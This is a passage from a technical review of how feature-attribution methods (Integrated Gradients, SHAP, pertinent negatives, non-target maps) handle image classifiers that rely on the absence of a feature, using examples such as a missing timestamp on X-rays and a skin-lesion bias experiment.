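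Encoded absence is also stricter than some earlier uses of "not" to describe neurons. Mu and Andreas compared where a neuron is active with where each concept appears to find a logical description of the neuron, which could include terms such as "not dog". Hesse and colleagues object that a neuron can be inactive on dogs without being inhibited by them. For example, a neuron that detects only cars would match "not dog", but adding a dog beside the car wouldn't necessarily lower its activation.

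### Why the map is blank

Suppose again that the timestamp can appear only in one corner, and treat it as a single feature x. The score for "no timestamp" is f = 1 − x, so an image without a timestamp has x = 0 and a score of 1.

The slope is −1 everywhere, so Integrated Gradients multiplies the difference between input and baseline by −1. The attribution is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 if the baseline is also clean and (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 if it contains the timestamp. With a single feature, the Shapley value is the change in score from baseline to input, which is f(0) − f(0) = 0 for the clean baseline and f(0) − f(1) = 1 for the one with the timestamp.

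| Method | Baseline | Attribution at the empty corner |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | −1 |
| Gradient times input | Clean | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value | Clean | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, Shapley value | With the timestamp | 1 |

The zeros are correct relative to the clean baseline, because the network gives the baseline and the input the same score and there is no difference to divide among the pixels. A real X-ray also contains a body, so the rest of the map may not be blank, but the corner still gets zero attribution.

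The gradient does better in this example, because its value of −1 correctly shows that adding the timestamp would lower the score. A heatmap of absolute values would highlight the empty corner. However, a real timestamp has many pixels, and a detector may respond only when most of them are bright. For example, a detector for a four-pixel mark could be ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), with the score equal to 1 minus the detector's output. On a clean image, brightening one pixel slightly has no effect, so the gradient is 0 at all four. Integrated Gradients with the mark as its baseline gives each pixel ¼, because the gradient at each pixel is −1 for the first quarter of the path and 0 for the rest.

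Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores close to zero and conveys a complete absence of signal, so that the map shows properties of the input and not of the baseline. These two properties conflict when the absence of a signal raises the score. A clean black image gets the maximum score of 1 for "no timestamp", and only an image that contains the timestamp gets 0. Checking the baseline's score, as they advise, can still help, because if the black image already scores highly for the class, the map doesn't explain that part of the score.

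Whether SHAP can attribute a prediction to a feature's absence depends on how the user describes the input. Lundberg and Lee require a property called missingness, which gives zero attribution to any feature missing from the input. If the user lists "timestamp" as a feature that is either present or missing, its absence therefore gets zero attribution.

If the features are instead the values at each place, an empty corner has a value that SHAP can compare with background images. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the timestamp has a weight of −1 and appears in a share p of the background images, the empty corner gets −1 × (0 − p) = p. This is ½ when half the images have the timestamp, but only 0.01 when 1% do. The map would therefore barely show a rare timestamp's absence, even though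 adding the timestamp lowers the score by 1 in both cases.

### When the timestamp could be anywhere

Now suppose the timestamp can appear at any of P places. The score is 1 if all of them are empty and 0 otherwise, and the input is a clean image.

If the baseline differs from the input only by having a timestamp at place j, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both assign 1 to place j and 0 to all other places. This map is misleading because a timestamp at any other place would have lowered the score just as much.

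*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes how to average attributions over many baselines drawn from a distribution. If each baseline has one timestamp, placed at random in one of P places, each place gets an attribution of 1 with probability 1/P and 0 otherwise. The average attribution for each place is 1/P, so the map is flat. A 224 by 224 pixel image has room for 88 non-overlapping timestamps of 50 by 10 pixels, so each place gets about 0.011.

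Each place also gets 1/P when the baseline has timestamps in all P places. The Shapley calculation removes the timestamps one at a time, and the score stays at 0 until the last one is gone. Each timestamp is equally likely to be the last, so they share the credit equally. More generally, all the places are empty and the network treats them alike, so any complete method must give them equal attributions if its baselines and its calculation also treat them alike.

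The flat map is correct, since every place matters equally, but it doesn't show what is missing. A network that checks the same places for a logo gets an identical map when its baselines contain logos. After the usual rescaling, the map highlights the whole image, as it might for a network that relies on overall brightness.

A correct saliency map exists if the missing timestamp would always appear in the same place, and a suitable baseline can produce it. But if the timestamp could appear anywhere, no location distinguishes its absence from that of a logo, and a map with only one number per pixel can't represent the difference. The fixed-place map has a milder version of the same problem, because it highlights an empty corner without showing what would have to appear there.

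### Finding a baseline that contains the missing feature

A good baseline for a missing feature would contain that feature, get a low score for the class and otherwise match the image. An engineer who knows about the timestamp can make one by printing the timestamp on the clean X-ray, but doesn't need a saliency map to discover it. The map's usefulness therefore depends on whether any general-purpose baseline would contain a timestamp that nobody has thought of.

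*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* starts from a related problem, in which a black baseline gives black objects zero attribution. Any single-colour baseline does the same to objects of its own colour. The article also gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar of 0, which would be fatal. A baseline of 0 gives this measurement no attribution, even though it is a dangerous value rather than a missing one.

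The article examines several alternatives, most of which can help with black pixels but not with a missing timestamp:

| Baseline | Black ball | Missing timestamp in a black corner |
|---|---|---|
| Each pixel at the colour furthest from its own | The ball turns white, so it can get attribution | The corner turns solid white and has no timestamp |
| Blurred copy of the image | The ball's edges change most | The corner stays empty |
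| Random colours | Most of the ball changes | The corner contains noise |
| Training images | The ball usually changes | The corner has a timestamp in a share p of the images |

Only the training images contain timestamps, so they are the only reliable way to show that one is missing. A network might mistake a white or noisy corner for a timestamp, but its designers can't count on that. Nobody has to know about the timestamp in advance, as long as it appears in the sample.

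The training images also differ from the input everywhere else. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that Expected Gradients, which uses training images as baselines, often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. These errors could easily hide the attribution for a rare timestamp. If 5% of the training images have the timestamp, each at one of 88 places, the average attribution of each place is about 0.0006.

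The usual tests of baselines don't help to choose a baseline for explaining absences. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses deletion tests, which replace the highest-ranked pixels with an average value or a blurred copy. Baselines of training images and random colours did better than most, but the article doesn't conclude which baseline is best. A map that correctly highlights an empty corner should do badly in these tests, because an averaged or blurred corner still has no timestamp, so the model's score doesn't fall. The test would have to add the timestamp instead.

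A generator could supply the missing feature. *GANMEX* criticises the common practice of treating the baseline as an afterthought and uses a generative network for attributions that compare one class with another. If a generator turned a clean X-ray into a similar one that the classifier labels "cancer", it might add the timestamp without anyone having to specify it. Like StylEx's generator, it could do this only if it had learned to draw the relevant feature. It might also add a tumour, and the attribution would then be divided between the two.

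### Pertinent negatives

Another approach is to draw the missing feature. Doctors use the term pertinent negative for a finding whose absence supports a diagnosis. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, but no sputum or chills. The symptoms present fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu.

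For an image, a pertinent negative is a small addition that would change the predicted class, and so has to be absent for the prediction to stand. The method starts with an image of class t and searches for an addition δ that minimises

c × max(Sₜ − S′, −κ) + β Σ|δᵢ| + Σ δᵢ² + γE

Here Sₜ is the score of the original class after the addition, and S′ is the highest score of any other class. The first term falls as S′ rises relative to Sₜ, and stops falling once S′ is ahead by κ. The next two terms keep the addition small and confine it to a few pixels. The last term discourages unnatural additions, because E measures how badly the altered image is reproduced by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct real images. The constants c, β and γ set the weight of each term. The search can only add brightness, because δ cannot be negative.

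Dhurandhar and colleagues applied this to a network that classified MNIST digits with 99.4% accuracy. For one 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top that would turn it into a 5. For a 4, it was a line that would turn it into a 9. The added strokes were often clearer with the autoencoder than without it.

A pertinent negative is a feature whose absence from the image counts in favour of the class. It differs from a negative region in an ordinary saliency map, which is a part of the image that counts against the class, such as a stray curve on a 4.

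Like a saliency map, δ has one number per pixel. But each number is an amount of brightness to add, so δ is a recognisable picture of the missing stroke. It could also show a missing timestamp, which a flat map cannot. If the timestamp could be in any of 88 places, however, the search would return it in only one, although the other 87 would do equally well. A reader might conclude that only this place matters unless they saw several solutions.

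Pertinent negatives also can't distinguish a default answer from active suppression. The search depends on Sₜ − S′, which is the same for both networks in the earlier table. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation. A counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on the added feature, but not which class score the feature affects.

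In tests on digits, invoices and brain scans, adding the pertinent negatives changed the prediction every time. The search is designed to find features that do this, so the result shows only that the search succeeds. Dhurandhar and colleagues asked experts about 45 invoices that a network had sorted by risk, and the experts found 94.7% of the pertinent negatives suitable. For one low-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was that the vendor did not come from a high-risk country. Every absence in such data can be named, so the explanation doesn't have to locate or draw it. The experts judged whether the reasons made sense to them, which doesn't establish that the network used those reasons.

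Hesse and colleagues object that the image tests cover only digits and equate absence with black pixels. This is reasonable on MNIST, because the black background contains nothing. In a photograph, black pixels may belong to a dog or a tyre, so it is unclear whether a network relies on their blackness or on the absence of something else. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most prominent pixel value of a colour image, such as the median or the mode, as "no signal". In a photograph of a white dog in snow, this would count much of the dog as absent. The same choice of value arises for pertinent positives, the smallest set of present features that is enough for the prediction. *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) describes setting all other features to zero or another default value.

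Dhurandhar and colleagues expect pertinent negatives to be most useful when classes are similar. A microwave lacks so many features of an aeroplane that listing them would overwhelm the reader. But in photographs, similar classes also make it hardest to add features without removing others. To give an Irish setter a spaniel's snout, the search would have to replace the setter's own, darkening some pixels and brightening others. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the loss of the setter's snout, the presence of the spaniel's, or both.

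## Tests on models that rely on an absence

To test whether a saliency map reveals a missing feature, an evaluator has to decide which pixels the map should highlight. This is easy if the feature would have appeared in a known place, because the evaluator can check whether the map highlights that empty place, but much harder if the feature could have appeared anywhere.

### How benchmarks score a missing mark

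Zhou and colleagues score attribution over the joint effective region. In their example, where a watermark appears on the top or bottom edge, this region covers both edges, so a map that puts all its attribution on the empty top edge scores 100%. It would score 0% if only the edge with the watermark counted. They point out that earlier tests often used this narrower region and could therefore reject correct maps.

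A wrong map can also do well when it is scored against the joint region. If the network uses only the top edge, a map that highlights the watermark on the bottom edge still scores 100%. An evaluator can rule that map out by erasing the watermark and checking that the prediction stays the same.

In the bird experiments, only one class had the planted signal, so the joint region was the same in marked and unmarked images. Zhou and colleagues plotted the two classes separately and found that the maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They don't report an average for each class, only an overall 69% for SHAP, which combines all the signals.

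They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, the network probably locates the watermark when there is one and otherwise predicts the negative class by default. Second, methods such as LIME hide parts of the image. They can hide a watermark that is there but can hardly construct one in an empty rectangle, so on an unmarked image the network's output changes only for reasons unrelated to the watermark. Attr% makes this hard to notice because it divides by the map's total, so its value doesn't show whether the map is nearly blank.

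SHAP's failure is harder to excuse because Zhou and colleagues used the whole test set as its background data, and about half of those images had the watermark.

*Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) describes a similar problem with brain scans. Many explanation tools rank the pixels and build an explanation from the highest-ranked ones. But a tumour can appear in any part of the brain, so every pixel is equally important to the answer "no tumour", and there is no obvious way to rank them. The paper concludes that none of the existing tools can explain an absence.

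*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* leaves missing objects out of the scoring. Under the rule Conditional 1, an image with the small box and no large box gets the label 0. If the image also contains the letter B, either erasing the small box or adding the large one would change the label to 1. The label depends on both the presence of the small box and the absence of the large one, but SMERF's ground truth lists only the small box.

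For other groups of images, the ground truth lists no relevant object. Under the rule "large box", this is true of all six groups without the large box, and under "both boxes", it is true of nine of the 12 groups. Over the seven rules, the total is 21 of 72 groups.

The omission is understandable, because SMERF places its objects at random. A missing large box could have been at any of 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions in a 64 by 64 image, so there is no small region for a map to highlight. But this means the scores don't measure whether a method can explain an absence. The paper suggests that SMERF's main ideas could be extended to problems that require counterfactual explanations, for which saliency methods are unsuitable.

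### Finding the missing feature in other images

Hesse and colleagues look for the missing feature in images that contain it. Their first technique, non-target attribution, uses an ordinary attribution method in four steps:

1. Choose the class t to explain, such as "no cancer".
2. Collect images from other classes, or a varied set of images.
3. For each image, compute a map of the score for t, even if the network predicts another class.
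4. Look for regions with negative attribution. They contain features that seem to lower the score for t, so the absence of those features may count in favour of t.

For example, the network with active suppression has a "no cancer" score of 1 − 2x, where x is 1 if the timestamp is present. With a clean baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the empty corner of a clean X-ray an attribution of 0. If the X-ray has the timestamp, the corner's attribution is (1 − 0) × (−2) = −2.

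This also solves the problem of the flat map. A map of a clean X-ray can't show what is missing when the timestamp could be anywhere, but on a marked X-ray the timestamp is in one place and the viewer can see what it is. The heatmap has to show the sign of each value, because a map of absolute values would make the timestamp look like evidence for "no cancer".

A non-target map, like an ordinary saliency map, explains one class score at a time. It is therefore also blank for the network that predicts "no cancer" by default, unless the engineer computes it for the difference between the two class scores.

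Some classifiers have only one output, so the score for one class is the negative of the score for the other. For these classifiers, the non-target map is the usual map with its signs reversed, so it adds no information.

The second technique is based on feature visualization, which normally searches for the input that activates a neuron most strongly. For the earlier neuron ReLU(a − b), where a stands for an Irish setter's features and b for a spaniel's snout, the search produces a setter without a spaniel's snout. Nothing in that picture shows that adding the snout would lower the activation.

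Hesse and colleagues look for the input with the lowest activation instead of the highest. The search can start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels to lower the activation, or it can go through real images and keep the patches with the lowest values. Both methods have to use the value before the ReLU, because the ReLU gives 0 for both a spaniel's snout alone (a − b = −1) and an empty image (a − b = 0).

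The same neuron shows why non-target attribution can fail. Suppose ReLU(a − b) is the score for "Irish setter" and the image shows a spaniel, so the setter's features are absent (a = 0) and the spaniel's snout is present (b = 1). The score is 0 for this image, for the black baseline and for every image on the path between them. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns 0 to the snout, although adding the snout to a picture of a setter would lower the score from 1 to 0. Minimization still finds the snout, which is a good reason to use both techniques.

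Both techniques use existing algorithms. Some adversarial attacks compute the gradient of a class the network did not predict, and earlier work on feature visualization also included minimization. Hesse and colleagues claim to be the first to use these calculations to find concepts whose absence matters.

They also warn that a negative attribution does not prove an encoded absence. Attribution maps are noisy, and the interpretation assumes that whatever replaced the highlighted concept would have no effect on the score. Suppose a score falls when one part of an image is bright, and a white label covers that part. With a black baseline, the label gets a negative attribution. But if the skin under the label is just as bright, removing the label does not change the score, because the network responds to brightness and not to the label's absence.

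### A motion detector and a green pixel

Hesse and colleagues first tested their techniques on a network whose weights they set by hand, so they knew exactly what it computed. The network follows a model of how flies detect motion. Some of a fly's neurons respond to motion in one direction and are inhibited by motion in the opposite direction. This helps the fly distinguish sideways motion from an approaching predator, which produces motion in several directions at once.

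The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer detects left-to-right motion, L, and right-to-left motion, R. One output computes L − R and the other computes (L + R)/2. If each kind of motion has a strength of 1 when present, the outputs before averaging over the image are:

| Motion in the video | L − R | (L + R)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 1 | ½ |
| Both directions | 0 | 1 |

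The first output therefore encodes the absence of right-to-left motion. When the video contained only left-to-right motion, Integrated Gradients highlighted that motion but did not show that the opposite motion would have mattered. The most activating patch did not show this either.

The non-target map for the first output, computed on the video with both motions, gave the right-to-left motion a negative attribution. The least activating patch showed the same motion. For the second output, the lowest activation was 0, which correctly indicated that no motion suppresses it.

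The next network learned its weights from 20,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 coloured pixels that were not green. Half of the images also had a green pixel, which put them in class 1, and the rest were class 2. The number of non-green coloured pixels had the same distribution in both classes, so it did not help predict the label.

The class 2 output learned a positive weight for red and blue pixels and a negative weight for green ones. Its average value was 0.22 on class 2 images and fell to −0.11 when Hesse and colleagues inserted a green pixel. On a class 2 image, Integrated Gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels, because the image had no green pixel. The red and blue pixels support the output, but they appear in both classes, so they cannot explain why the network chose class 2. When the researchers computed the class 2 map on a class 1 image, the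 green pixel received a negative attribution.

The non-target maps also showed that the class 1 output encodes the absence of red pixels, although red pixels don't help separate the classes. So an encoded absence is not always a useful clue or a sign of bias. In this network, it arose because the weights of the two outputs mirror each other.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which swaps parts of two images until the prediction changes. It identified the green pixel as the decisive feature but could not show whether the network used its presence, its absence or both. An ordinary class 1 map would also have shown that green mattered. The non-target map also shows that green lowers the class 2 score, which matters when someone tries to remove a bias.

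### Inserting patches into photographs

The ImageNet experiments test whether networks trained on photographs also encode absences. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most. They pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels (about 5% of a 224 by 224 image) into a random corner of each image and measured the channel's activation again.

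They compared the channel's least activating patches with its most activating ones and with random patches, which create similarly abrupt edges. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network | Average activation, no patch | With a random patch | With a least activating patch | With a most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
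| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The least activating patches lowered the average activation by 65% in VGG19 and 81% in ResNet-50 relative to random patches. The effect grew with patch size. With 64×64-pixel patches, VGG19's average fell to −0.38, compared with 2.41 for random patches.

The researchers also tested Mu and Andreas's logical descriptions of channels, such as "not dog". If "not" meant suppression, inserting a patch of a dog should have lowered the channel's activation. For the VGG19 channels with such a description, the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the supposedly excluded concept. This supports the researchers' objection to such descriptions.

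The results for ViT-B/16 are harder to interpret. The token that summarises the whole image hardly responded to the inserted patches, so Hesse and colleagues recorded the lowest activation among the tokens that each represent part of the image. That value may come from the inserted patch itself, so it does not show that the patch weakened the response to the rest of the image.

The problem is milder in the convolutional networks. The researchers averaged each channel's activation over all positions, including those covered by the patch, and they had chosen patches on which that activation was very low. Some of the drop may therefore come from the patch's own positions. In ResNet-50, they also measured the activation before the network adds the features carried over from the previous block, so the effect on later layers may be smaller.

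All 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16 showed a statistically significant drop compared with random patches. But the definition of a concept includes any family of patterns with a shared effect on the neuron, whether or not a person could name it. A neuron with both positive and negative weights will usually have some pattern that lowers its activation, so the high counts are less surprising than they seem. They also don't show how often a network relies on the absence of something a person would recognise.

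Hesse and colleagues use image patches to show three ResNet-50 channels that respond to features of one class and are suppressed by features of similar classes. One channel helps the network recognise border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed, which would help to separate similar breeds. However, they selected three patches by hand from eight candidates to make each concept clear, and the full sets for two channels contained several different concepts. They report that the pattern recurred across channels but do not count how often.

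In a further test, the researchers took each image that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important channel, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the image's border. This changed the prediction for 84% of images, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that shows a German shepherd can change a prediction by adding evidence for "German shepherd", even if it doesn't suppress anything.

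Hesse and colleagues therefore repeated the test without letting any neuron's activation rise above its original value. The prediction then changed for 8.2% of images, compared with 3.5% for random patches. This is the best evidence that suppression affects ImageNet predictions, though the effect is much smaller than the 84% suggests. Hesse and colleagues consider the 8.2% conservative because the patches came from a single channel, and using several would probably change more predictions.

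### Removing a bias from a skin-lesion classifier

In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to colourful patches. A classifier can learn that a patch means "benign" and also that a missing patch means "malignant". This would be dangerous for a patient whose benign lesion has no patch next to it, and worse for a patient whose malignant lesion does.

Hesse and colleagues planted this bias in a controlled form by adding a synthetic patch to the benign half of 1,168 training images. They trained a ResNet-50 variant in three ways: with no correction, with a penalty on attribution inside the patch for the true class, and with that penalty plus a second one on attribution inside the patch for the other class. Only benign images had patches, so the first penalty discouraged the network from using the patch to raise the "benign" score, and the second discouraged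 it from using the patch to lower the "malignant" score.

The first penalty may not be enough. Suppose the patch adds b to the "benign" score and subtracts m from the "malignant" score, so that the gap between the scores changes by b + m in favour of "benign". If b and m are both 1, the gap changes by 2. If the penalty reduces b to 0, the gap still changes by 1, and the network can restore the full effect by raising m to 2. A map of the "benign" score would then show no reliance on the patch, although the prediction depends on it as much as before.

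The table gives accuracy on the validation images, averaged over five training runs:

| Training | Benign, with patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Penalty for the true class | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Penalty for both classes | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

When no image had a patch, average accuracy was 0.51 with no penalty, 0.77 with the first penalty and 0.81 with both. A network trained on unbiased images also scored 0.81. Hesse and colleagues take this match as a sign that their method removed the bias.

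The test with the bias inverted, where only malignant lesions had a patch, does not support such a strong claim. Average accuracy rose from 0.02 with no penalty to 0.41 with the first penalty and 0.59 with both. The increase from 0.41 to 0.59 is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.03 for each. But the network still relied on the patch. It classified 88% of malignant lesions correctly without a patch and only 43% with one, so adding the patch turned at least 45% of them from correct to incorrect.

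The paper gives no inverted score for the network trained on unbiased images. That network had never seen a patch, so the patch might have disrupted its predictions too. Without its score, we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the planted bias. The direction of the errors does fit the bias, because the patch made the corrected network more likely to predict "benign" for both kinds of lesion.

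This was hard to see in the maps. When the bias was inverted, the patch received 8% of the attribution with both penalties, compared with 47% with no penalty. The training had directly rewarded low attribution in the patch, so low attribution was no longer independent evidence that the network ignored the patch. Stammer and colleagues had found the same problem when they trained a network to produce better Grad-CAM maps and its accuracy barely changed.

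Accuracy on unbiased images can also hide the problem. In another experiment, only half of the training samples had the bias. All three versions of the network scored 0.82 or 0.83 on images without patches, so the bias seemed harmless. With the bias inverted, they scored 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64. Testing only on unbiased images would have shown no benefit from either penalty.

The gains were smaller for a vision transformer. Penalising both classes instead of one raised accuracy from 0.56 to 0.60 with the bias inverted and from 0.71 to 0.74 without patches. The paper gives no standard deviations for these results, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

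The correction also requires information that an engineer may not have. The penalties need a mask showing where each patch is, and Hesse and colleagues tuned the penalties' strength on unbiased data. An engineer who knew about the patches and could mask them might instead paint them out or add them to images of both classes. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a correction must account for both scores than as a way to repair a classifier.

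### When the missing feature is hard to find

Non-target attribution needs images that contain the missing concept. Someone with the training data will often have such images, because a network usually learns to react to a timestamp from images that have one. But they may be hard to find. If 1% of images have the timestamp, a random sample of 100 images will include no timestamps 37% of the time.

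In the skin-lesion experiment, the extra maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training. For a network with 1,000 classes, mapping every class requires 1,000 maps per image instead of one.

Hesse and colleagues suggest first using minimization to find promising images. For each channel of ResNet-50, they took the images that contained the ten least activating patches and computed non-target maps only for those. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random images. The search finds images with stronger negative signals, but an engineer would see a lot of negative attribution in random images too.

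The same difficulty arises with the skin-lesion images, where maps of malignant lesions had an average negative attribution of 927 even before the researchers added a patch. Adding the patch raised it to 1,469 and lowered the "malignant" score from −0.06 to −0.73. Negative regions in a single map would not be good evidence of suppression, since they also appear without a patch, but this comparison is because it uses the same images with and without one.

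A negative region, like a positive one, does not show which property of the region matters. If the model relies on the absence of blur or noise, there may be no distinct region for the map to highlight.

When no suitable images exist, an engineer could generate them. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) recommends this for scans classified as having no tumour. It argues that masking parts of such a scan reveals little, and instead constructs a similar scan that the classifier assigns to the other class. The new scan could show which missing feature would have changed the classification, whether a tumour or an artefact such as a timestamp. But Hesse and colleagues warn that such changes can also delete existing content, so it may be unclear whether the prediction relied on the deleted content or on the absence of the added content.

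None of the researchers' own experiments tests whether a person could discover a missing feature without knowing about it beforehand. In the experiments with the motion detector, the green pixel and the skin lesions, the researchers knew the missing feature in advance, and for ImageNet there is no ground truth. The same group also ran the tests with vision transformers, so these are not independent replications.

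Neuroscience provides some independent support for minimization. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained deep networks to predict how neurons in macaque visual cortex respond to images. They used these models to find the images that would excite each neuron most and least, keeping overall contrast equal so that the least exciting images wouldn't just be faint ones. Many neurons had one feature that excited them and another that suppressed them. These neurons were already active when the animal saw a blank grey screen, which left room for their activity to fall. Hesse and colleagues' constructed neurons need a source of positive activation for the same reason.
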